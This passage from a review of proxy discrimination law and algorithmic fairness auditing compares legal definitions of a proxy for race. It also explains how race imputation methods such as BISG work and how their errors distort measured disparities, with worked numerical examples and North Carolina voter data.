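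Fagan's argument about intent may be more useful now that disparate impact liability is being scaled back. Suppose a college knows that an applicant's high school reveals race almost perfectly for a fifth of its applicants, and that test scores and grades would serve its purpose equally well. If it keeps using the high school anyway, Fagan argues, a court could treat this as knowing discrimination. Reliance measures could supply part of the evidence by showing that the feature affects decisions and that the model would work as well without it.

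### When should a proxy count as race?

*Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (Hellman, 2025) argues that statistics alone can't settle what counts as a proxy. People who call a feature a proxy for race usually want to know whether the law should treat it as if it were race. If it should, anyone who used the feature would have to meet the same high standard of justification as someone who used race itself, but not every use would be wrong.

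Hellman sorts existing definitions of a proxy into three types. Statistical definitions include Prince and Schwarcz's. Under theirs, as under the Federal Reserve's, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because of its link with the protected trait. Under historical definitions, past discrimination must explain the link. In Gabbrielle Johnson's version, the feature need not be correlated with race today. Under intentional definitions, such as the one in *Feeney*, someone must have chosen the feature for its link with the trait.

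These definitions give conflicting results for two of Hellman's examples. In one, a life insurer's algorithm uses membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease, although the law bars the insurer from using genetic information. In the other, a bank's algorithm uses zip code, though no one intends to exclude Black or Latino borrowers.

| Definition | Is group membership a proxy for genetic risk? | Is zip code a proxy for race? |
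|---|---|---|
| Statistical (Prince and Schwarcz) | Yes | No, because it also reflects wealth and income |
| Historical | Probably not | Yes |
| Intentional | No | No |

Hellman says the choice between them depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects certain traits. If discrimination requires a person to take race as a reason for acting, an algorithm will almost never discriminate by proxy unless someone instructs it to. If it is enough that race causes the treatment, many more features could count as proxies.

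Hellman takes the causal view and believes the law protects race and sex because treating people differently on those grounds is especially likely to demean them. A feature should therefore count as a proxy if race or sex helps cause the result through it and if using the feature expresses something similar to using race or sex itself. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, expresses much the same thing as rejecting women, so attendance there counts as a proxy for sex. Zip code plausibly counts as a proxy for race because people associate it with redlining, though Hellman considers this a closer case. Being the first in one's family to attend college does not count, even if a university favors such applicants to admit more Black and Latino students.

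Hellman's account is hard to apply to machine learning. A model might infer race almost perfectly from a mixture of browser settings and shopping times. Nobody associates those features with race, so using them would express nothing demeaning, and they would apparently not count as a proxy under this account. Yet the model would treat people much as if it had a race column. Hellman does not defend the underlying view of discrimination in this paper, and neither family of measures can test what using a feature expresses.

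### Proving direct discrimination by an algorithm

The framework from Weerts and colleagues, which applies to UK and EU claims of direct discrimination, is closer to something a court could use. Beyond showing proxy capacity in the ordinary sense, the claimant has to show that the feature is inextricably linked to the protected trait, that it significantly influenced the decision, and that the claimant was worse off as a result.

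UK courts ask whether everyone a rule disadvantages has the protected trait. In *James v Eastleigh*, a swimming pool was free for people who had reached the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Everyone aged 60 to 64 who had to pay was a man, so the rule directly discriminated by sex, even though men aged 65 and over got in free.

The EU's Court of Justice has been somewhat more flexible. In 2021 it held that an employer's ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a belief. But it said a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require them. The match with religion therefore doesn't have to be exact, since a few people might wear a large sign for political reasons.

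Courts often ask whether the person would have been treated better "but for" the protected trait. Weerts and colleagues conclude that the link between the proxy and the trait must be close to deterministic. The proxy must also be a reason for the decision, not just part of the background. Suppose a women-only gym fires an employee for stealing from the changing room. She had access to the room only because she is a woman, but the gym fired her for theft.

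This approach would miss most racial proxies in machine learning. In the Northside insurance example, 20% of the customers who pay the extra $20 belong to group A. A claim would therefore fail the UK test, even though the model raises the price because most people in Northside belong to group B. The claimant would have to allege indirect discrimination instead, which the insurer can try to justify. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that they describe only the clearest cases, and that passing their tests doesn't show that a model is lawful.

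Searching for combinations of features could uncover stronger links to race, but it also turns up false ones. Suppose half the population is Black. Ten unrelated people who share some combination of features have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being Black. An analyst who checked 100,000 such combinations would expect about 98 to seem to identify Black people perfectly, just by chance. Weerts and colleagues warn about this. A claimant would need to confirm any link in new data.

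### Estimating race from names and addresses

Nearly all of these tests require data on race. Outside mortgage lending, auditors often have to estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a person's surname with the area where they live:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the area. The sum runs over every group r′. A newer version, BIFSG, adds the first name.

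Suppose everyone is either Black or white, and 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white. If 0.3% of all Black people and 0.1% of all white people live in the same area as a person with that surname, the estimated probability that the person is Black is 0.4 × 0.3 / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 67%.

The method assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. This is not quite true, because relatives often share a surname and live near each other.

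Regulators have relied on these estimates in major cases. In 2013 the CFPB and the Justice Department ordered Ally to pay $80 million over auto-loan pricing, and similar cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota followed. Republican staff in Congress called the method "junk science".

### How wrong labels mix the groups

An auditor can label each person with their most likely race and then compare the groups. Xin and colleagues show what happens to such a comparison when some labels are wrong. With no other variables in the regression, the expected result for people labeled j is:

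Σ (share of people labeled j who truly belong to group k) × (true average for group k)

The estimate for each label therefore mixes the true group averages. If the labeling errors are otherwise unrelated to the outcome, the estimated differences between groups tend to be smaller than the true ones.

Xin and colleagues measured the effect using records of 1,851,858 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. They estimated each voter's race with BIFSG and assigned a monthly car insurance premium based on zip code, age and gender. The table compares other groups' premiums with those of white voters. The "mixing alone" column shows the gap that would remain if wrong labels only mixed the group averages. Of the two columns just before the three gaps, the first is calculated from the study's counts and the second comes from the study.

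| Group | Voters | Members labeled correctly | Labels that were correct | Gap, self-reported race | Gap, mixing alone | Gap, imputed race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 31,452 | 57% | 67% | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |
| Black | 433,825 | 65% | 74% | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic | 93,774 | 79% | 74% | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Other | 54,639 | 13% | 20% | $2.53 | $1.33 | $2.93 |
| White | 1,238,168 | 91% | 86% | – | – | – |

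Mixing reduces the Black–white gap in two ways. About 22% of the people labeled Black were white, which helps lower the average difference for that label from $2.66 to $2.08. The method also labeled 140,072 Black voters as white, which helps raise the average for the white label by $0.37. The remaining gap is $2.08 − $0.37 = $1.71.

Xin and colleagues prove that mixing reduces the overall variation between groups if errors in each direction balance. They describe the errors between Black and white voters as comparatively balanced, but 140,072 Black voters were labeled white and only 82,036 white voters were labeled Black. The proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to these data, although mixing did reduce the gap for every group.

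In practice, the estimated gap for Black voters was 29% too high, not too low. It was still 28% too high after adjusting for age and gender, and 31% too high after also adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment. After either adjustment, the estimates for the other three groups were within six cents of the true gaps.

### When the outcome and the race estimate share an address

The Black–white gap grew because the errors depended on where people lived. A method that uses addresses tends to label white people in Black neighborhoods as Black, and Black people in white neighborhoods as white. If premiums also depend on the neighborhood, people with similar premiums tend to get the same label.

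Suppose two zip codes have equal populations, and every resident is either Black or white. One is 80% Black, and everyone there pays $40. The other is 20% Black, and everyone there pays $30. In both versions of the estimate below, 20% of the labels for each group are wrong.

| Race labels | Average for people labeled Black | Average for people labeled white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True race | $38.00 | $32.00 | $6.00 |
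| Wrong at random within each race | $36.80 | $33.20 | $3.60 |
| Based only on zip code | $40.00 | $30.00 | $10.00 |

The two race estimates are equally accurate, but one understates the gap by 40% and the other overstates it by two-thirds. An auditor therefore can't tell from their accuracy which error to expect.

The North Carolina errors followed this pattern. For every 100 more Black voters a zip code had than the statewide share would predict, the difference between the method's count of Black voters and the true count (estimated minus true) rose by about 22. (The paper's formula defines this error with the opposite sign, but its reported averages match the direction given here.) The effect may be larger in this study than in a real audit, because the assigned premiums could vary only with zip code, age and gender, not with people's own driving or credit records.

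The shared address also makes reliance harder to measure. If the race estimate depends mostly on address, it will label almost everyone in Northside as group B, leaving too few people labeled group A to average race out of the price reliably.

### Correcting a test of proxy capacity

Imputed race also affects tests that don't involve a model. Sharma's distributional proxy test looks for values of a feature at which the share of group members reaches a threshold. If the analyst uses estimated probabilities of membership, the expected result for people with a given value is:

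pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀

Here p is the true share of members, μ₁ is the average estimated probability for actual members, and μ₀ is the average for everyone else. With perfect estimates, μ₁ is 1 and μ₀ is 0. If the average estimate across all applicants is right, imperfect estimates pull a high share down toward the base rate, which is the group's share of the whole population.

In Sharma's example, the group is half the population, μ₁ is 0.9 and μ₀ is 0.1. A feature value whose true share is 95% appears to have a share of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, so it would wrongly pass a test with a threshold of 95%. Sharma corrects this by putting the threshold through the same formula, which lowers it to 86%.

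The adjustment can be much larger for a small group that is hard to identify. If the group is 10% of the population and its members have an average estimated probability of 0.6 of belonging to it, then μ₀, the average for everyone else, must be about 0.04 for the overall average to equal 10%. With Sharma's usual strength of evidence, the threshold falls from 68% to 42%. The correction reduces the need for data on known race but doesn't remove it, because the analyst needs a sample of such data to measure μ₁ and μ₀.

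The correction also assumes that, among people of the same race, the estimates don't vary with the feature under test. Sharma notes that this fails when a lender tests zip code with estimates based on address. The correction can then wrongly flag a zip code. Suppose a zip code is 90% Black and the method's estimates there average 90%, as they should if its census figures are right. The estimates don't understate the share, so they need no correction, but the lowered threshold of 86% would flag the zip code even though its true share is below 95%. If the analyst instead assigned everyone their most likely race, and surnames made little difference, the apparent share would be too high, at 100%.

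### Alternatives to a single estimate

An auditor can report a range of possible disparities. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from a zip code, 80 of them Black and 20 white, and approves 50. Without knowing each applicant's race, the auditor can say only that the lender approved between 30 and 50 of the Black applicants, or 38% to 63%. Its approval rate for white applicants could be anything from 0% to 100%. Names and other information can narrow these ranges.

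Xin and colleagues also describe BIRDiE, a method that uses surnames to correct the estimated disparity. It assumes that a surname is unrelated to the outcome once race, location and the other recorded facts are known. This may be reasonable for many loans, but not if the model uses names.

Better data would avoid much of this difficulty. Xin and colleagues point to a UK government proposal for trusted intermediaries that would hold demographic data and test a company's decisions without telling the company anyone's race. An auditor could then use self-reported race, even when the model relies heavily on addresses.
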